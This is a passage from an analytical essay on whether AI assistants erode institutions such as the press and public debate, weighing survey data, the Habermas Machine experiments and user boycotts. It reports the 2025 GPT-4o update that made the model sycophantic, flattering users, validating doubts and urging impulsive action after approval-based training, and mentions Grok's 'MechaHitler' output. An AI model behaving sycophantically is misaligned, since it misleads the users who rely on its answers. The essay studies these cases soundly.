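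One of the paper's footnotes even describes universities defending themselves. Legal database companies once offered law schools cheap access on condition that the schools trained students on the companies' platforms. Universities responded by building free public collections of law, and several are still running.

### Compared to what?

Perlman (2026), in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*, focuses on one problem of method. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, sums it up as "compared to…what?" Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", but mostly describe how institutions are supposed to work. Perlman wants to know how particular AI tools change actual universities and courts, for better and for worse. He is dean of Suffolk University Law School, which has embraced AI,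 and he disclosed that Claude helped him draft the response.

His best example is legal help. Many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer, so their choice is between imperfect AI help and no help. A tenant facing eviction might now be able to file a defence that she could not have written alone.

Courts have to read the filings that people produce with AI. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* describes courts around the world flooded with AI-generated filings, particularly from people who represent themselves, and a similar problem at newspapers, academic journals and legislatures. The effort of writing used to limit the number of submissions, as it did with letters to MPs. Some of these institutions stopped accepting submissions, as the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did at first, and others now use AI to sort what they receive.

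The flood is stronger evidence of strain on institutions than most of what Hartzog and Silbey offer, and it fits the pattern of a diffuse harm. But the strain comes from volume, so a court could relieve it with more clerks, simpler forms or better filters, and might end up serving people it used to exclude. Hartzog and Silbey dismiss such benefits as "surface-level". Other writers go further than Perlman and expect assistants to restore respect for expertise.

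Horwitz thinks the two sides are using different standards. On his reading, Perlman is doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as applying a precautionary principle, which justifies acting against a catastrophic and irreversible threat before the proof is complete. He therefore considers the "compared to what" objection somewhat beside the point. He values Hartzog and Silbey's paper for treating institutions as social processes and not just as producers of verdicts and degrees. But the precautionary argument applies only if there is some reason to think the damage would be irreversible, and the law schools' response to the databases suggests that institutions can recover.

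### Errors in assistants' news answers

The man in the newspaper example got accurate answers, but assistants' answers about the news are often flawed. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers, which were in 14 languages.

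The assistants did worst on sourcing. In the EBU's breakdown, which Library Learning Space reproduces, 31% of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The attribution failures matter most for Hartzog and Silbey's argument, because a reader who can't tell where a claim came from can't hold anyone responsible for it.

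Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. A gap this wide suggests that much of the trouble came from how Google had built Gemini rather than from anything common to all assistants. Results had also improved somewhat since the BBC's first test, published in February 2025. The EBU (2025) nonetheless called the problem systemic because it appeared in every language, market and assistant tested.

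Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, so they have a stake in the result. The study also graded only the assistants, so it doesn't answer Perlman's question. The significance of a 20% error rate depends on whether assistants are compared with a careful newspaper or with gossip on social media. AI companies have since replaced the models tested. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the test on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures.

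### Lost visits to publishers

Few people have yet replaced the press with an assistant. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly international survey, reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and that 1% call AI their main source. The British media regulator Ofcom found that one in five Britons use AI to access news, though the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

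Across 27 countries, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Most of the gap exists because only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news. Among those users, roughly four in nine always or often click through. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in four for ChatGPT users. Both figures are self-reported.

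These figures give a rough upper limit on the direct loss. If everyone who uses a chatbot for news and seldom clicks through had stopped visiting publishers entirely, publishers would have lost about 5% of the public. They would have lost a larger share of their visits, because chatbot use is most common among the keenest followers of news, at 18%, against 7% of people who get news once a day. But the keenest followers are also the least likely to have given up other sources, so the real loss from chatbots is probably well below the limit.

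AI answers in search results may be the bigger problem for publishers. In a nine-country survey, 57% of people had seen an AI-generated answer from a search engine in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Readers can therefore stop clicking through to news sites without choosing to use an assistant. People who use AI for information also say they use news sites and search engines less, with the larger drop in search. Publishers could lose both direct visitors and those who come from search engines. Google does switch off its AI summaries for some queries about breaking news.

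None of these surveys measures visits or income. The fall in Wikipedia's human traffic is firmer evidence because it is based on actual visits, but Wikipedia doesn't depend on advertising. The later steps in the newspaper example, from lost readers to a dismissed reporter to an unwatched council, are still inferences.

### Trust in assistants and trust in the press

Most people don't trust assistants more than they trust newspapers, though we might expect them to if assistants were taking over the authority of the press.

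| Who was asked, in 2026 | What they trust | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Most news, most of the time | 37% | Reuters Institute |
| General public | News from chatbots | 20% | Reuters Institute |
| People who don't use chatbots | News from chatbots | 17% | Reuters Institute |
| Chatbot users | News from chatbots | 44% | Reuters Institute |
| People who used AI for news | The answers they got | 72% | Simon |

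The two surveys covered different countries and used different questions, which may explain the gap between 44% and 72%. Users trust chatbots far more than non-users do, but that doesn't show that using them creates trust, because people who already trust a chatbot are more likely to try it. The figures also compare assistants only with the press, so they don't show whether anyone trusts an assistant more than a judge or a professor.

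Trust isn't the main reason people turn to AI. In the survey Simon describes, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, and only 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. This fits Hartzog and Silbey's argument well, because the man in the example found something quicker than his newspaper without ever deciding that the newspaper was untrustworthy.

Assistants' credibility may depend on the press. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* that people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands those answers cite. An AI company that relies on a newspaper's reputation without helping to pay for its reporting is free riding, and would lose a source of credibility if the newspaper closed.

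Trust in the press was falling long before assistants existed. Putnam dated Americans' retreat from community life to the 1960s. Horwitz adds that respect for roles and rules inside institutions had also weakened, and cites the New York Times in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, when reporters objected to the conduct of the separate opinion section and its editor lost his job. Horwitz calls AI "an accelerant" of a decline that was already under way.

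The figures for 2026 give little support to the idea that AI speeds up the loss of trust in news. If it did, trust should fall faster where people use AI more. Overall trust in news fell to its lowest level since 2015, and it dropped by five percentage points in both the United States and Britain, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Yet Press Gazette reports that the use of chatbots for news did not rise in either country that year. It grew mainly in Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Across 26 countries, 70% of people thought media owners had too much influence over the news, and 70% thought politicians did.

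One year's figures can't rule out an effect. AI slop could lower trust in the news among people who have never asked a chatbot about it, and a count of chatbot users wouldn't include them.

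## The argument that assistants improve public opinion and debate

The philosopher Dan Williams expects assistants to push public opinion back towards evidence and expertise, although AI slop may lower trust in the news ("How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", 3 March 2026, cited in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). If he is right, one of the main benefits of assistants is that they give similar answers.

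### Why assistants might restore the influence of experts

Newspapers and broadcasters once decided who could address a large audience. Social media took much of that power away, and views that editors had kept out, including conspiracy theories and quack science, gained supporters. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams's argument that social media showed voters ideas that elites reject and made it easier to organize around them. Social media also rewarded commentators for playing to their followers. Williams doesn't think that viral fake news brainwashed people.

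Williams calls assistants "a technocratising force", meaning that they return influence to experts. He thinks this partly because AI companies hope to make large profits by selling expert-level help, and partisan or false answers make the product worse and can bring lawsuits.

He also thinks assistants can explain expert opinion better than most experts do. A vaccine leaflet gives every parent the same explanation, but an assistant can find out what worries a particular parent, go through the evidence on that point, and answer the tenth follow-up question as politely as the first. Experts who try to educate the public often sound condescending, and some people may accept an explanation from a machine that they would resent from a professor.

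In *Pro-social media*, an essay that Williams builds on, Matthews compares assistants to American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, which gave viewers a broadly shared picture of the world. Matthews expects assistants to have a similar effect because they give much the same answer to anyone who asks the same question without much context. After a US immigration agent shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on the social network X asked its assistant, Grok, whether she had tried to run him over. Grok answered that she hadn't, although Elon Musk owns Grok and X and many of his followers wanted a different answer.

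People often ask AI assistants to check claims on X. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%), though these posts were evidently hard to judge. A separate analysis of 169,137 exchanges found that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences.

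Williams's argument implies a positive externality. A parent who asks an assistant about vaccines for her own child may also become a better-informed voter and neighbour, which benefits other people, but nobody pays her or the AI company for that. Economists who worry that markets oversupply harmful products would expect markets to undersupply this benefit.

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative". Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that he bases it mainly on his own extensive use of assistants.

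### Burn-Murdoch's test with simulated voters

Burn-Murdoch tested the idea later the same month in a Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. He had already used the same data to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

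James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist who criticized the test in UnHerd (2026), describes its method. Burn-Murdoch set up language models to play the part of users, and gave half of them beliefs drawn from the survey. The simulated users then discussed political subjects with the main assistants. To estimate a user's opinion after the conversation, Burn-Murdoch averaged the user's first position with the assistant's answer:

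new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × assistant's answer

Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but moved conservative hardliners towards the centre. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly to the left but moved those on the far left towards the centre. The pattern held after Burn-Murdoch allowed for differences in which assistants each party's supporters use. He also found that assistants almost never agree with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which are unusually common among people who post on social media.

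The result about extremes depends largely on the formula. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a centre-left assistant always answers −2 and a centre-right one +2.

| User's old opinion | After the centre-left assistant | After the centre-right assistant |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.4 | −7.6 |
| 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| +10 | +7.6 | +8.4 |

The gap between the extremes shrinks from 20 to 16 with either assistant. Even an assistant that moved its answer halfway towards each user's view would reduce the gap to 18. An average of two positions always lies between them, so the formula can't represent a user who reacts against the assistant and becomes more extreme. Burn-Murdoch measured where assistants' answers lie and found them less extreme than hardliners' views, but he assumed that people move towards those answers.

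Rosen-Birch objects that the study Burn-Murdoch cites for the 20% weight doesn't support it, because the researchers had told the models to persuade people. The objection is sound, so the size of the effect is unknown. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion are hard to bring about, which is a reason to expect a small effect.

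Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still moved towards the centre when the assistants knew their politics. But a language model playing a voter may not draw out flattery the way a real person does over months of conversation. Matthews names sycophancy as his biggest doubt, because an assistant that supports one user's delusions is no longer giving everyone the same answer.

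An opinion also doesn't always become more accurate when it moves towards the centre. An assistant that persuades someone that vaccines don't cause autism corrects a mistake, but one that makes a voter slightly more favourable to higher taxes may have changed how she weighs one good against another, and no expert can tell her the correct weight.

### When experts are wrong or divided

Williams concedes that experts are sometimes wrong, and that a narrower range of views could be dangerous when they are. Network television carried a narrow range of views. In 1961 CBS dismissed the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the American South. The networks relied heavily on official sources, and viewers who switched to a rival channel would have found much the same limits.

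Assistants also match expert opinion less closely when the experts disagree with one another. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, found this when they compared 15 models' responses to 885 statements about economics with nearly 46,000 answers from leading economists. The best model chose the economists' most common answer 65% of the time and the worst 45%. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, came within one step of the most common answer on a five-point scale for 97% of statements.

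The models were also overconfident. Their average confidence rating was 7.5 out of ten, compared with 5.8 for the economists. On health, education and welfare, the models chose "agree" 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the economists. Only the economists could abstain, which may account for part of that gap. Even so, a reader who relied on the models would often have thought a question was more settled than it was.

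How often assistants express uncertainty varies by company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "uncertain" for 33% of statements, more often than the economists did (21%), while Grok 4.1 did so for fewer than 1%. This difference suggests that a company can build an assistant that reports doubt. Companies have since released newer models, and Gürdal and Torul left optional extended reasoning switched off, so current assistants may do better.

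### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Debate takes more than better-informed opinions, and deliberation is hard to organize for large numbers of people. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. An election does the first two, and a citizens' assembly does the last two but has room for only a few people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of American consultations on who should receive donated kidneys, which led to a widely praised new system but took 20 years.

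Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to speed this up. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

In a typical session, five people each spent five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements from the five opinions, and a second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election, using a counting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

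The participants rated and ranked the top drafts, and their votes picked a winner. Each participant then wrote a private criticism of the winning draft. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, the group voted again, and everyone chose between the first winner and the revised winner. The process took about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never spoke to one another.

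### What the experiment found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

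More importantly, the groups became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the gain amounts to roughly one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 23% of discussions to 39%.

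Agreement stayed the same when 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement. But views also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general. The machine's advantage would then be speed, since it does in seconds what takes a person minutes.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Majorities still gained more support than minorities did.

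Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts, but they had only about 125 discussions to test this on and could have missed a modest effect. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one didn't, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed could agree on a false statement.

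### Other trials of AI in deliberation

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) report a randomized trial in real online conversations about a divisive topic. They gave one person in each pair an AI assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The partners of those people reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither side's views on policy changed. AI can therefore improve a debate without reducing the variety of people's views.

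Evidence from larger exercises is harder to interpret. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, where people met by video in groups of eight to ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and intervened when someone was rude. Participants also had about ten hours of discussion, balanced briefing papers and panels of experts, so comparing them with people who didn't take part can't isolate the software's effect.

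Much of the later work tries to involve more people. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later version of the essay on the trilemma, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking wide approval among thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Anyone could check the statements from one stage against those from the stage before. A view held by one person at every table might still disappear in the first stage, even though 100 people share it.

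*Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI has made mediation faster but hasn't saved participants any effort, because they must still read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would remove the limit on how many people can take part, but the people represented would no longer hear one another's reasons.

### What a shared statement can leave out

Critics of the Habermas Machine think that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. On this view, the point is for people to reason freely with one another, and a system that searches for the most acceptable wording may hinder that. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a "settled disagreement", which people endorse because it describes the dispute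 fairly. This reply addresses the worry about false unanimity, but not the worry that a model composed the reasons and the participants only graded them.

People who deliberate in person may also come to trust one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen these relationships, not replace them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people lose this benefit when they deliberate privately through an AI, and consider it an open question whether an agreement lasts if the parties never met. Whether it does probably depends on the task, since two communities trying to end a feud need to like each other, but neighbours who need an agreed text for a planning objection may not. Privacy also has an advantage, because people may be franker when nobody can see who wrote what.

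*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticizes the focus on deliberation itself. It argues that deliberative theories replace "the jostle of politics" with cool reasoning by ideal citizens, and proposes studying how AI affects lasting publics, meaning groups of citizens who stay together and influence what others do. For instance, a statement of common ground about a library closure doesn't make anyone responsible for checking next year whether the council kept its promise. A local campaign group can do that, even if its members argue badly.

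Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions but used to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. That is where most people already use assistants, and the Habermas Machine is poor evidence of assistants' effects there. Everyone in the group gave the machine their views and could vote on its statement and criticize it. The assistant that drafted the library letter had input from only one woman, so it had no reason to mention the neighbours who would rather spend the money on buses, and they had no chance to correct what it wrote.

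### When convergence is useful

Two people can reach the same answer because each has looked at good evidence, or because both accepted the same default. The reason matters if the answer is wrong, because mistakes partly cancel out, and somebody may notice them, only when people make different ones.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a new tram line, and the public acts on their average. If each person's error has variance *s*², and a share *r* of that variance comes from errors that everyone has in common, then

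variance of the average's error = *s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

As the number of people grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks almost to zero, but the shared error remains. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people, using invented values. "Typical error" is the square root of the variance.

| Situation | One person's typical error | Share in common (*r*) | Typical error of the average |
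|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, independent sources | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| No assistant, some shared sources | 10 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Everyone consults one assistant | 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

The assistant makes each person twice as accurate, but it makes the collective judgement about 14 times worse than that of a public whose members think independently. The judgement is slightly better than that of a public that already relies on some of the same newspapers and rumours. With these numbers, the assistant helps if more than about a fifth of the variance was already shared. Williams's case is therefore strongest where social media has spread the same falsehood widely, and weakest where people know different things from their own experience.

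Public debate relies on individuals who notice a mistake and tell others, as well as on averaging many opinions. If 1,000 people read a false claim and each has a 1-in-200 chance of spotting the error, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If 900 of them accept an assistant's mistaken answer instead of checking, the chance falls to 39%, and if 990 do, it falls to 5%. A society can tolerate widespread agreement as long as enough people still check claims for themselves and others listen to them.

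Checking one assistant's answer against another's is useful only if the two make different mistakes. Gürdal and Torul found that 13 of their 15 models, which came from five companies, agreed more readily with market-oriented economists than with those who favour intervention. Someone who asked ChatGPT and then Gemini might take their agreement as confirmation even if both leaned the same way.

More variety between assistants would help only if it came from different evidence or methods. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* describes a bad outcome in which models fragment and people choose the one that reinforces their views. There are early signs that users are sorting by party, although for now the assistants' answers differ less than their users do. According to *Fact-check?*, people who ask Grok to check claims lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic.

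Whether people form a view before or after asking an assistant also affects how independent their errors are. In the Habermas Machine experiment, participants wrote down their own opinions before they saw the machine's output. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that simply showing people an AI-written consensus may be "leading the witness". Someone who asks an assistant what to think about a tram line before forming a view may be led in the same way, and any local knowledge she has may never reach the debate.

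Television's consensus on civil rights eventually changed. Matthews notes that within a few years of Smith's dismissal, he could have said the same things on air without trouble, because attitudes in the country and its newsrooms had changed. Assistants can follow a change like that only if people who disagree with them keep publishing their reasons where AI companies will find them.

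## The argument that users and competitors do correct AI companies

Williams expects profit to keep assistants accurate, which assumes that customers leave a product that misleads them. According to the website AI Productivity's summary of his essay, he also argues that people of every political leaning need reliable information, and that a company whose assistant gave demonstrably biased answers would badly damage its reputation. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), by Eric Levitz, likewise argues that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to spread accurate information.

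An essay in UnHerd also argues that few people would choose an assistant advertised as telling them what they want to hear. Even partisan commentators present themselves as plain speakers. The writer concedes that a company might quietly tilt its answers to please one party, but expects most people to pick whichever assistant is most useful to them.

The argument also depends on users being able to leave easily. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who supports a boycott of ChatGPT, says that moving to a rival takes ten seconds and that "the switching cost is essentially zero", in a passage reproduced in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*. Many users do leave. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* puts ChatGPT's churn rate (the share of users who stop using an app over a given period) at 25%, the lowest of any major assistant, compared with 36%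 for Claude.

Ten seconds is an underestimate for anyone who has built something on the product. The person who posted Bregman's argument disclosed that their own organization, OneDay Health, still used an OpenAI model in its clinical decision tool. Someone with years of saved conversations has the same problem on a smaller scale.

These writers argue that a company's interest in accuracy happens to match the public's. That would help with false answers about vaccines, but not with accurate answers that draw readers away from a newspaper. None of the writers argues that users and competitors correct diffuse harms as such.

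The closest thing to an argument that markets can correct a diffuse harm concerns social media. R Street Institute's *Social media platforms have incentives to get the truth right* discusses Community Notes, the system on X in which contributors write corrections to other people's posts. X has also let people build bots that write notes, and one bot produced more than 1,000 that contributors across the political spectrum rated helpful. R Street concludes that platforms have a strong incentive to provide accurate information as well as popular content. The notes show that some users want accuracy enough to work for it, but not that X would lose many customers without them.

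### Two reversals in 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

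OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, but its account of the cause complicates the market argument. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a form of approval training, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

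Both of OpenAI's measures of what ordinary customers wanted pointed towards more flattery. The company corrected the model only after its release, when people complained. In Hirschman's terms these complaints were voice, and OpenAI mentions no loss of customers. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over faults in a model's behaviour, even if trial users liked the model. That promise is sensible, but it means overruling what customers in a trial prefer.

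In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and users objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying that GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit, the thread quickly filled with complaints. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much users valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

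Some of the anger was about things other than warmth, and OpenAI also raised its usage limits and began to show people which model had answered them. Its concessions went mainly to paying users. Still, the episode suggests that the company will yield to upset customers whether they want a model to have less personality or more.

Altman said that GPT-5 would become "warmer", and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* describes per-user customization as the company's long-term solution. That would settle many disputes about tone. It might also make protest harder, because people in April could compare notes on a change they had all received, which would be more difficult if their assistants were adjusted differently.

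### The QuitGPT boycott

Users in both 2025 episodes complained about their own experience, while the QuitGPT boycott was about what OpenAI did elsewhere. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. At that point the organizers said more than 17,000 people had signed up.

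A military contract made the boycott much bigger. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had asked the US Department of Defense for legal guarantees that it would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the government refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Within hours, on 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

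The research firm Sensor Tower estimates how people use apps. The figure for 9–15 March below comes from *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), and the others come from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| Measure, United States | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, 28 February | +295% | the day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average, 28 February–3 March | +200% | the previous 30 days |
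| ChatGPT uninstalls, 9–15 March (peak week) | about +200% | the app's average |
| ChatGPT daily users, start of March | −2% | the previous week |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | +51% | the day before |

The 295% figure compares a single Saturday with the Friday before it. The averages are more informative. People were deleting ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate and were still doing so two weeks later. But few people delete the app in a normal week, so even three times as many deletions made little difference to the number who used it each day.

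The organizers' own totals are much harder to interpret. At one stage they claimed 700,000 participants on their website while speaking of tens of thousands who had signed up to cancel, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. By 2 March they claimed 1.5 million, which Farrant (2026), in *Cancel ChatGPT*, explains included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the site. A few days later, FOX 13 reported 2.5 million, again counting pledges and shares. Even if all 2.5 million had been separate people who left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

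### How long the effect lasted and what OpenAI changed

Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store on 28 February, a month after ranking 124th. It had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Huang wrote in June that ChatGPT had led every day since, although by much less than before. Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. ChatGPT kept growing too, and in May it became the fastest mobile app ever to reach a billion monthly users.

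The boycott doesn't account for all of Claude's gain. ChatGPT's rivals were catching up before the Pentagon deal, and Fortune (2026) had already reported in early February that Gemini's share of the app market had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had also raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER. A cautious reading is that the boycott gave Claude a week of unusual publicity, and that many of the people who tried it that week found it good enough to keep.

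OpenAI kept the contract but changed its terms on 2 March, three days after agreeing to it. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement.

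The concession was real but limited. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, and the contract still allows "all lawful purposes". The new language doesn't address weapons, Anthropic's other concern. The original text already barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control, so the department partly controls that limit. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, and that it supplies models only through the cloud, whereas fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the weapon itself.

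OpenAI presents the new clauses as a clearer statement of what the department had always accepted. The timing suggests that public anger was a bigger reason for adding them, though outsiders can't tell how much of the pressure came from lost customers and how much from bad press. Uninstalls peaked a week after the change, so the new wording evidently didn't satisfy everyone who was leaving.

The organizers have since turned to elections. In their new campaign, described in QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, they ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman that opposes much AI regulation.

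### Why people acted over the Pentagon contract

QuitGPT is good evidence against the claim that users never punish a company over a public matter. People left even though the contract didn't make ChatGPT slower or less accurate. Some may have been protecting themselves, since an American could reasonably fear being watched, and others probably wanted to hurt a company whose president had funded Trump, but neither motive is a complaint about the product.

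The case also met the conditions for punishment by users unusually well. Everyone could notice the contract because it made the news on a particular day. They could trace it to one company, which had announced it. They had reason to think that leaving would matter, and Bregman encouraged them by saying that investors were watching OpenAI's subscriber numbers "like hawks". They could also switch to a comparable product from a company that had just publicly refused similar terms. The contrast didn't have to be complete for users to punish OpenAI. A commenter on the post about Bregman pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the US government use its models for missile and cyber defence.

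The narrowing of public debate can't be traced to a particular date or company. If letters to MPs become more alike, the change will take years, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will probably all have contributed. No AI company has made headlines by refusing to help people write to their MPs, so an angry user would have no obvious competitor to switch to.

A company doesn't always lose customers after a visible scandal. Matthews recalls that Grok once called itself "MechaHitler", and that British authorities later investigated it because it seemed to have few controls to stop people making nude images of real children. According to Fortune, Grok's share of the app market grew from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to early February 2026, though it might have grown faster with a better reputation.

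### Whether a careful company can keep its users

Anthropic lost a contract by refusing, but the refusal didn't make Claude any worse for its users. The boycott therefore can't show whether people would accept a worse product to protect a public good.

In the earlier worked example, the standard assistant is worth $10 a month to each user, and each person's use does $15 of harm spread over everyone. Suppose a rival company offers a careful assistant, which sends people to the newspaper's own report instead of summarizing it. Users find this less convenient, so the careful assistant is worth only $8 to them, but it does just $3 of harm.

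| Situation | Gain from own use | Share of the harm | Result for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the standard assistant | $10 | $15.00 | −$5.00 |
| Everyone uses the careful assistant | $8 | $3.00 | +$5.00 |
| One in ten is careful: a careful user | $8 | $13.80 | −$5.80 |
| One in ten is careful: a standard user | $10 | $13.80 | −$3.80 |

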